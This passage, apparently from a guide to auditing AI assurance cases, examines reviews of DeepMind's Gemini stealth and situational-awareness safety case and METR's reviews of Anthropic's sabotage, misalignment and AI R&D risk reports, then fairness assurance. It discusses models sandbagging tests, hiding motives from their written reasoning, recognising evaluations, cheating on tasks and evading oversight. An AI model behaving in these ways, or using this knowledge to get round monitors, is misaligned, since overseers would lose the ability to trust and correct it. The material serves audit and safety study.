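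Nobody in either incident was hiding anything, so severe harm doesn't always require stealth. But the counter-examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents. An accident that gets through once among many thousands of harmless changes doesn't show that someone could cause the same damage on purpose without unusual skill. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid huge positions from his employer. That is a closer match because he acted deliberately, although DeepMind could answer that he needed a good deal of stealth.

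Even without the counter-examples, the premise lacks support, because DeepMind had the burden of proof and offered only the analogy.

DeepMind labelled the support for its premise about situational awareness "expert consensus" and cited two sources. One, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't establish how much awareness it needs. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways misaligned models could fail without any situational awareness, but DeepMind left that discussion out.

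### What the tests support

For each claim, two reviewers compared how likely the test results would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and gave verbal ratings. They thought the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
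| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real deployment | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind's safety case depends on the bottom row. The top claim is about what the model could do in deployment, but the tests provide good evidence only about what it did during testing.

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. A third required long-term planning, so a stealthy model could fail it by planning badly. The reviewers thought the other two revealed little about stealth. In one, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time, which could reflect persuasiveness or hurried users.

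The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them require the model to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model could also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools or gives up early.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for an awareness test. A model that knows it is being tested could hide that knowledge by failing, and DeepMind would count the failure as evidence of safety. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but took no measures against it.

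### Three counter-cases

All three counter-cases argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The first is that the tests can't establish that the model lacks the two abilities. It combines the problems above with general limits of testing, and the reviewers think any one of these objections would suffice if it were strong enough. They point out, for example, that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the calculation used for the pharmacy chatbot, that would take about three billion independent tests without a failure. This objection would defeat any case for a high-risk system that relied on testing alone, so it is little help in judging Gemini in particular. The objection that the awareness tests are too narrow is more useful to DeepMind,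 which could respond by writing more varied tests.

According to the second counter-case, DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or who can shut the model down. Reviewers get tired, come to trust a system that usually works, and may face more output than they can read. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once, which human employees rarely do. If AI helps build the monitoring systems, the oversight is no longer fully independent of what it oversees.

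The third counter-case concerns process. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, testing the finished product is never enough, and the manufacturer must also show that its working practices keep the product safe. DeepMind offered no evidence that it controls changes between model versions, that anyone independent had checked the testing software, or that managers would maintain oversight under commercial pressure. It also offered none about its safety culture or the competence of its safety staff. DeepMind may have had such evidence without publishing it, so this counter-case shows a gap in the published case but not necessarily in the company's practices.

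### What published documents could settle

The reviewers could settle questions about the text without DeepMind's help. They could establish that key terms were undefined, that the cited research didn't support the claims attached to it, and that most of the awareness tests were alike. These findings are fairly secure because any reader can check them against the paper.

Besides the harm threshold, the auditors had to supply their own model of the system, analysis of how it could cause harm, and assessment of how rigorous the case needed to be. They judged that it needed to be very rigorous because the potential harm was severe, many people could be exposed to it, and nobody could be sure of stopping it. A different harm threshold or a narrower definition of internal deployment could change that judgement. The auditors couldn't find out how oversight at Google works in practice, and they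 did not estimate confidence in the top claim because too many defeaters were unresolved.

Closer contact could have saved a lot of this work. The reviewers say that with it they might have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and waited for those before continuing. Their four person-months paid for only one round of criticism, without a formal reply from DeepMind. Their recommendations to developers are mainly about giving the next reviewer less to guess:

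- State which decision the case supports, and which version and deployment it covers.
- Provide a model of the system and its surroundings, a hazard log with reasons to think it complete, and a target for tolerable risk.
- Explain why each test is informative about real use, and what the testers did about sandbagging.
- Identify the weakest parts of the argument and the evidence that would overturn it.
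- If some evidence is confidential, say that it exists and what it supports, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.
- Publish the case in the organisation's name instead of employees' names, since the organisation is responsible for the decision and individuals may find criticism uncomfortable.

### Whether the case supported a deployment decision

The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, but they weren't sure DeepMind had meant it to support one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a summary published with the model, cites the case. However, in the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the capability levels for misalignment are "intended for illustration only" and have no explicit criteria for accepting risk. If the case was only a research exercise, many of the missing documents are easier to excuse.

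Google's later reports suggest that the argument does influence decisions. In November 2025 Google applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of the 4 stealth tests. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google still set no explicit criteria for accepting risk based on these tests, but it used the argument to discount a worrying finding about a model it released. It seems fair to hold an argument used this way to the stricter standard.

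The argument has a formal role under the April 2026 framework. Google now treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, and one of those levels concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level needs periodic assessments of the remaining risk. Google requires a full safety case only at higher levels, so a model could become capable of undermining oversight without triggering one.

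The inability argument has also weakened quickly. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable condition for when it would stop holding. The reviewers pointed out that developers are working to increase situational awareness because it makes models more useful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's safety report on that later model. Google says there that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the stealth and awareness level. He also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often, which makes low scores harder to trust. Google has added a platform for monitoring AI agents, so its argument now has to rely more on controls and less on inability.

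The reviewers nevertheless praised the case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release those tests publicly. They also said that DeepMind was unusually open about possible defeaters, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind alone. A developer that published only a favourable summary would have given them much less to criticise, and they worried that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their cases.

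### Safety engineers' wider criticism

Supporters of safety cases for frontier AI often cite the record of such cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. In those industries, engineers first define the system and its setting, then identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and decide how much risk is acceptable. The safety case explains and justifies that work. Without that work, a case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

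Much of this criticism applies to DeepMind's case. It considers three threats, in which a model could sabotage code, research or people's decisions. DeepMind described them in prose, without severity ratings or an argument that the list was complete. It then tested a finished model for the abilities it thought these threats required. If the list omits a threat, good results on those tests provide little reassurance about that threat.

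The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They also think that the tests AI researchers have designed could be an important part of one.

In a hazard analysis, engineers can usually specify what each part of an aircraft should do and ask what happens if it fails, but nobody can yet specify a language model's aims in that way. A hazard log for Gemini would also have the same completeness problem as C1 in the pharmacy example. Hazard analysis could still have improved DeepMind's case with modest effort. Six people working one day a week, with no inside information, found two routes to severe harm that DeepMind's theory did not cover.

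## Audits with private access: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic, has reviewed private versions of Anthropic's risk reports since August 2025. In these reports, which work like safety cases but are mostly prose, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has had far more information than Google DeepMind's outside reviewers, who had to guess at whatever Google DeepMind had not published. METR could also ask Anthropic questions, but it had to decide which answers to believe, and the public has to decide whether to trust METR's judgment.

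METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026:

| Review | Subject | What METR worked from | Verdict | What METR took largely on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, written answers, calls with staff | Risk is very low | Estimates of computing power, most answers to a checklist |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low, but one key claim is uncertain | What Anthropic said in private correspondence |
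| May 2026 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report and some non-public material | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't show it | The accuracy of the non-public material |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report | Risk is low, but the method is questionable | Every fact in the report |
| 5 November 2026 | Automation of research, in the August 2026 report | The private version, internal data, interviews | Risk was low, but models may have crossed a warning threshold | The accuracy and completeness of the data |

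### The pilot and its grades

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first risk report, as practice for requirements that the company's safety framework would apply to more capable models. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

The report covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued against all nine on the general grounds that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. DeepMind had made no such claim about its model's goals, arguing only that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm.

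In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded each claim on three criteria. "Analytical rigor" concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong the evidence is. "Adequacy of information" concerns whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. The third criterion is whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

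| Claim | Rigor | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
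| It adds little risk by poisoning training data | Sufficient | Non-critical issues | Agree |

"Non-critical" means that METR found at least one significant problem but didn't think it affected the report's main conclusion. METR didn't give any claim the lowest grade, "critical", which is for a problem severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion.

METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that a model with a secret motive would have to work out how to conceal it, and would probably leave traces in the reasoning it writes before answering. METR replied that a model might not need to work this out. If a model loses reward in training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn not to write such thoughts down, and someone reading its reasoning would then find nothing. A model could also learn to recognise a test without ever writing that it had. METR still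 thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original issues. Anthropic dealt with those by revising its report or by answering METR directly, a kind of exchange the DeepMind reviewers never had. But METR did not list the issues it dropped, so readers can't tell how many Anthropic resolved with new evidence and how many with a change of wording.

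The grading scale also has a weakness. If a report gives a hopeless argument for a conclusion that METR believes for other reasons, METR would have no grounds for grading it "critical". An auditor of a safety case has to determine whether the report demonstrates that the risk is low, but the grades are a better guide to whether METR thinks it is.

### The assurance checklist

Early in the pilot, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing, and asked the company to confirm each one with a brief explanation. It had done something similar with OpenAI for GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

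- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model did not do enough hidden computation between one word and the next to reason about complex matters out of sight.
- Nobody had penalised the model for writing down thoughts about scheming, deception or cheating.
- Nobody had seen the model do badly on purpose in a test, at any point in training.
- METR had enough access to get performance out of the model close to the best that Anthropic had seen.
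- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

Each answer is only an attestation, but the wording is specific enough that an engineer who knows the facts could notice a false answer. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. METR has published the questions but could not publish the answers.

In one reply, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because, as METR had warned, a model trained under such pressure might learn to keep its motives out of its reasoning. That was METR's strongest objection, and it would have looked hypothetical if METR had accepted the first answer.

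Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since it did the checking and reported the result. The episode is good evidence that follow-up questions catch honest mistakes, but no evidence that they catch lies, because a dishonest developer could have repeated its first answer and METR had no training records to check it against.

METR tried to guard against this with interviews. It asked to speak to employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge through its internal chat. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately. The design was sensible, but by the time of publication METR had managed to interview only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one suitable employee in five knew that an answer was wrong, METR would have an 80% chance of missing the error with one interview and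 about an 11% chance with ten.

METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach its performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used these estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. The estimates mattered to METR's assessment, but Anthropic removed them from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment of figures that METR itself had to take on trust.

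### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions as well as its argument. METR used four tests:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
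4. **Materiality:** whether the missing text bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

In the pilot, the redactions were small and concerned matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR thought they were reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred in the text, which only someone with both versions can verify. Two redactions were material. They covered the compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared about both.

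The next report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety, and METR suggested that the public safety label should also mention operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside, but none of the redacted text influenced METR's conclusions much.

These tests are limited to text that was in the report to begin with. By 2026 Anthropic was also answering many of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each of those answers should have been in the report.

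### Agreement beside uncertainty

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. This time there were four general claims:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's agreement |
|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agree |
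| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree |

METR's uncertainty about the third claim weakens the second, because finding no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could tell that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. The assessment had also missed some misbehaviour. On METR's own tasks, for instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. An assessment that misses minor misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task, might also miss something worse.

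The argument therefore depended more on the other claims, and the evidence for the model's limits was weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had originally said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that being asked again might have put pressure on them, and that Anthropic had not described the process in enough detail to tell.

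Even without other problems, a result of 0 out of 16 would be weak evidence. If 17% of all staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them, by the same calculation used for the pharmacy chatbot's test. The survey also measures opinion, while METR recommended tests that could put an upper limit on what the model can do.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence about some dangers, but much weaker evidence about whether a model is quietly poisoning training data, since the damage might not show for months. Nobody can use such evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it exists only after the release.

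METR labelled some of its objections "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had noticed that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with safety research, and METR objected that the report did not explain why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the reason privately. Readers still don't know the reason, but the label shows them where the public argument is incomplete.

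Some of Anthropic's private answers raised new doubts about its report. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere in the report.

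METR reviewed two versions of this report, the 11 February original and a revision Anthropic made in response to METR's comments. The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic considered how dangerous goals might arise from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but neglected earlier stages of training. This time METR published both reviews and listed everything it had dropped. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. That seems right for judging how well Anthropic assesses its own risks, but someone deciding whether to rely on the revised report needs the later review.

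Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, but it used its control only to have METR describe one minor issue in less revealing terms. METR said it wanted Anthropic to be able to redact parts of future reviews but not block their publication.

### A conclusion the report did not support

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument about Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey, and its summary counted one missing response as negative.

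METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic then revised the section. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion.

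By the standards proposed for the pharmacy audit, METR's review is an adverse opinion on the safety case for a system that METR considers safe. METR made this clear by stating its judgements of the system and of the safety case separately. A reader who looked only for the word "agree" would have missed the more important finding, which was about the safety case.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work, and that this speedup alone could be dangerous. By the autumn, this had become the main question.

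### One report, unequal access

Anthropic's August 2026 report was longer and more carefully structured than the pilot. In its chapter on misalignment, Anthropic set out eight main claims, two of them with numbered subclaims. One claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, a completeness claim that is often missing from safety cases. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which METR had raised in both sabotage reviews. The chapter also contains a review by Claude, though an auditor shouldn't treat the developer's own model as an independent reviewer. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

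Jurkovic and colleagues did what they called a relatively lightweight review of the misalignment chapter for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up the result in a heading, saying that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

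Other METR researchers had access to Anthropic's data at the same time, for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR therefore published two reviews of the August report, 16 days apart and based on very different levels of access, so citations need to specify which one. Jurkovic and colleagues could check whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent, but not whether its facts were right.

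The chapter on chemical and biological weapons went to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for a pilot review under Anthropic's most restrictive access tier. The reviewer has to judge whether a model's help would make a practical difference to someone building a weapon, and SecureBio has expertise in this that METR lacks. The chapter also has to account for the months when contractors used models without biological classifiers, so a favourable review would be more convincing if SecureBio had also seen traffic records.

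### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The wording of one sentence in the August report mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches that threshold (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself).

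*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

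The public sentence may have been true, but it presented as settled something that Anthropic privately considered open, and the difference determined whether the company had reached its own threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An auditor who checked only the redacted passages could easily miss a problem like this, because it is in the published text.

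In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

The pharmacy developer had to show that the chatbot's error rate was below the limit, with some margin for chance. By that standard, a central estimate just under two does not show that Anthropic was below its threshold. This seems the right way to treat an early warning, because a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold loses the time the warning was meant to provide.

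By November there was more evidence for this. Based on her reading of her colleagues' report, it seemed to METR's Ajeya Cotra that the threshold had already been crossed, as thezvi quotes her saying in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### How METR measured the speed-up

The review drew on METR's 11-week assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though it could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

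METR's clearest evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that changing an assumption about task difficulty produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

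Private access let METR include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Its estimate was therefore higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had earlier published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Without the newer models, a sceptic could more easily have dismissed the speed-up as a single jump.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

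In informal polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model increased their productivity, and on average they said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. In the spring, METR had been just as wary of surveys that supported Anthropic's reassuring conclusions, which suggests it applied a consistent standard.

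METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. If the overall rate had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, which is below the threshold if only AI's contribution counts. But the threshold refers to progress before AI assistance, and researchers were probably already getting some help from AI during METR's comparison period. A comparison with an earlier period could give a higher figure. Neither adjustment is precise enough to show whether the threshold was reached, so a threshold of this kind needs an agreed method of measurement.

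### The evidence that readers could not see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did not change METR's main conclusions, and METR could indicate where a redaction mattered. But Rodriguez points out that most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing from the public version.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked showing other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said he thought the company had made the right decision.

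METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and warned that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Infobae adds that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence. That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might reasonably have reached a different estimate from the same data.

Under METR's four tests, these redactions differ sharply from those in the pilot. They were extensive, and the missing text was central to the conclusions. In the pilot, only two redactions were material, and the public report at least described what they concerned. Anthropic's justification is plausible, since a method that speeds up one company's research could speed up another's. The risk in question was now fast progress itself, so the best evidence of it was also the most valuable to competitors.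 But only Anthropic and METR can judge whether every redacted passage would have helped a rival, and Anthropic made the final decision.

METR's finding about the July models also took time, appearing 16 weeks after the date it concerned. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The August report covered the July model. Anthropic had two newer models by the time METR said that the July models might have crossed the threshold.

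## Auditing a fairness claim

Computer scientists have proposed about 20 measures of fairness, according to Hauer, Adler and Zweig in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, and a system can pass one while failing another. An auditor therefore has to find out who chose the measure, when, and why before checking the result behind a claim such as "this lending model is fair".

### Turning "this system is fair" into an argument

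Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London have developed a method called trustworthy and ethical assurance, and *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies it to fairness. The method uses the same parts as a safety case. The top claim, "the system is fair", is too vague to test, so most of the work goes into intermediate claims that spell out what fairness means for this system. Whoever writes the case also has to write down any warrant that a lay reader couldn't supply.

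Kaas and colleagues use the example of a program that helps doctors predict which patients with Type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Under the top claim they put "the system does not discriminate against patients", and under that a narrower claim about marginalised groups of patients. Accuracy figures can support some of these claims, but others need different evidence, such as meeting records that show who took part in the design. They want claims about every stage from planning the program to retiring it, because a test just before release comes too late to fix a badly framed problem. They also consider the doctors, who might lose skills by relying on the program.

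The program's developers used 42,000 of 476,000 patient records for training and testing, and kept the 20 measurements that appeared most often. An auditor should ask about the 91% of records the developers left out. If poorer patients see a doctor less often, their records may have more gaps. Leaving out those records could make the program work worse for poorer patients without lowering its score on the remaining records.

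Hauer and colleagues start from the more modest top claim that the system is "fair enough" for a stated use. They propose bringing together lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and members of the affected groups to collect examples of decisions that might be unfair. For each type of example, the participants choose a measure that would detect it and a threshold beyond which the result is unacceptable. Developers turn these into tests, and the assurance case includes an argument that passing them is enough.

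This gives an auditor thresholds that people agreed on before seeing the results. A measure may need two thresholds, one for a sample with the real mix of applicants and one for a sample with equal numbers from each group, because mistakes about a small minority barely affect the average in the realistic sample.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not settle what fairness is, and a different set of participants could choose different tests. The stated use also matters. In their example, a company wants a hiring system that is fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. A system could meet that goal while mistreating people who are unlikely to sue.

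### A case study on financial news

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) adds a way to keep the evidence up to date. A team first agrees on its claims. Software then collects evidence from test results and from documents that many developers already write, such as model cards and data cards, which describe a model or dataset and its known limits.

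They demonstrate this on a system that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such signals, so a model that misreads news from poorer countries could steer investment away from those countries. The researchers aimed for fairness between the Global North and the Global South. They set out claims about the data (it includes diverse sources from both), the model (it is fair and accurate across regions) and its use (analysts and regulators can give feedback).

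The model was FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, and the researchers collected three sets of evidence about how it handled Indian news:

- **The dataset.** It had 8,987 items in each of the three categories, but its documentation lacked key information on how representative it was and how its creators had collected it. Software that recognises names found 5,622 items that mentioned an organisation or a country.
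- **Performance.** FinBERT classified 57% of the Indian items correctly, compared with a reported 88% on its original test data. Guessing would get 33%. The researchers also applied three fairness measures and found no significant difference between groups.
- **A what-if experiment.** One item reported that new car registrations had collapsed by 97%. Its label was negative, but FinBERT called it positive with 100% confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" made no difference, while removing a sentence about 1.68 million new cars changed the answer to negative. The researchers concluded that the model had a reliability problem, not a fairness problem.

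The drop from 88% to 57% looks like the most important result. It counts against the claim that the model is accurate across regions, even though the three fairness measures showed no problem. It isn't conclusive, because the people who labelled the Indian news may have applied different standards from those who labelled the original data. To check this, an auditor could have one team label matched sets of Indian and American news. The auditor would also want to know how many items were in each group the researchers compared, since a small sample can hide a large difference.

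The car example shows that FinBERT can misread a sentence for reasons unrelated to region, but one sentence can't show that region never matters. An auditor could swap the place names in all 5,622 items and count how many classifications change.

The study demonstrates a method but is not an independent audit, since the same researchers wrote the claims, chose the tests and interpreted the results. Automatic updates would keep the accuracy figures current but would help much less with the claim about feedback from analysts and regulators, because someone has to ask those people whether anyone listened to them.

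### An invented lending case

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan, and claims that the model is fair to applicants in group B. In one quarter, the lender approved 400 of 800 applicants in group A (50%) and 80 of 200 in group B (40%). The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.80. American employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group. The lender borrows this rule and reports that its model passed.

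| Claim | Artefact | What the artefact can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves group B at no less than 0.80 times the rate for group A | A metrics report | The ratio in one quarter |
| This ratio is the right measure of fairness | Minutes of a meeting | That a meeting chose it |
| The group labels are accurate | A data card | How the lender assigned them |
| Consultation shaped the design | Notes from a workshop with applicants | That the workshop took place |
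| The rejected applicants would have defaulted | The model's predictions | What the model predicted |

The ratio of 0.80 is exact for that quarter, but the claim is about how the model treats applicants in general, and another 1,000 applicants would produce a somewhat different ratio. The usual 95% interval is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/80 − 1/200 + 1/400 − 1/800), or about 0.094. The interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.96, so the data don't establish that the true ratio is at least 0.80. If the model had approved one fewer person in group B, the ratio would have been 0.79.

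With the same number of applicants, the lender would have needed to approve 95 people in group B for the whole interval to be above 0.80. If the true ratio were 0.85, the lender would need about 8,400 applicants in the same mix for even a 50% chance of showing that the ratio is at least 0.80.

The data don't show that the lender passed the four-fifths rule, and because the interval lies entirely below 1, they are fairly good evidence that the model approves group B less often than group A.

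An auditor who has the raw application records can check the metrics report in the usual ways. They can compare the number of rows with the number of applications received, recount each group, and run the metric code on a small dataset with a known answer. They can also confirm that this version of the model made the decisions and that loan officers did not override it.

The auditor should then look at subgroups. Suppose the model approved 60 of 120 men in group B but only 20 of 80 women. The men's approval rate is 50%, the same as group A's, while the women's is 25%. The ratio of the women's rate to group A's is 0.50, with an interval from about 0.34 to 0.74. Even this small sample shows a serious shortfall that the overall ratio of 0.80 hid.

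### What stays an assertion

The lender may have guessed applicants' groups from their names and addresses instead of asking them. Wrong guesses tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose 40 of the 200 people labelled B belong to A, and the model approved 20 of those 40. The corrected approvals are 60 of 160 in group B and 420 of 840 in group A, and the ratio falls to 0.75. The auditor could ask a sample of applicants to state their group, but some will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

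To test whether consultation shaped the design, the auditor can compare versions from before and after the workshop. If the developers had finalized the design a month earlier, the claim is false. If they made a change that participants had requested, the claim is more plausible, though they might have made it anyway. The auditor would learn more by asking participants what they requested and what happened to those requests than by reading the lender's notes.

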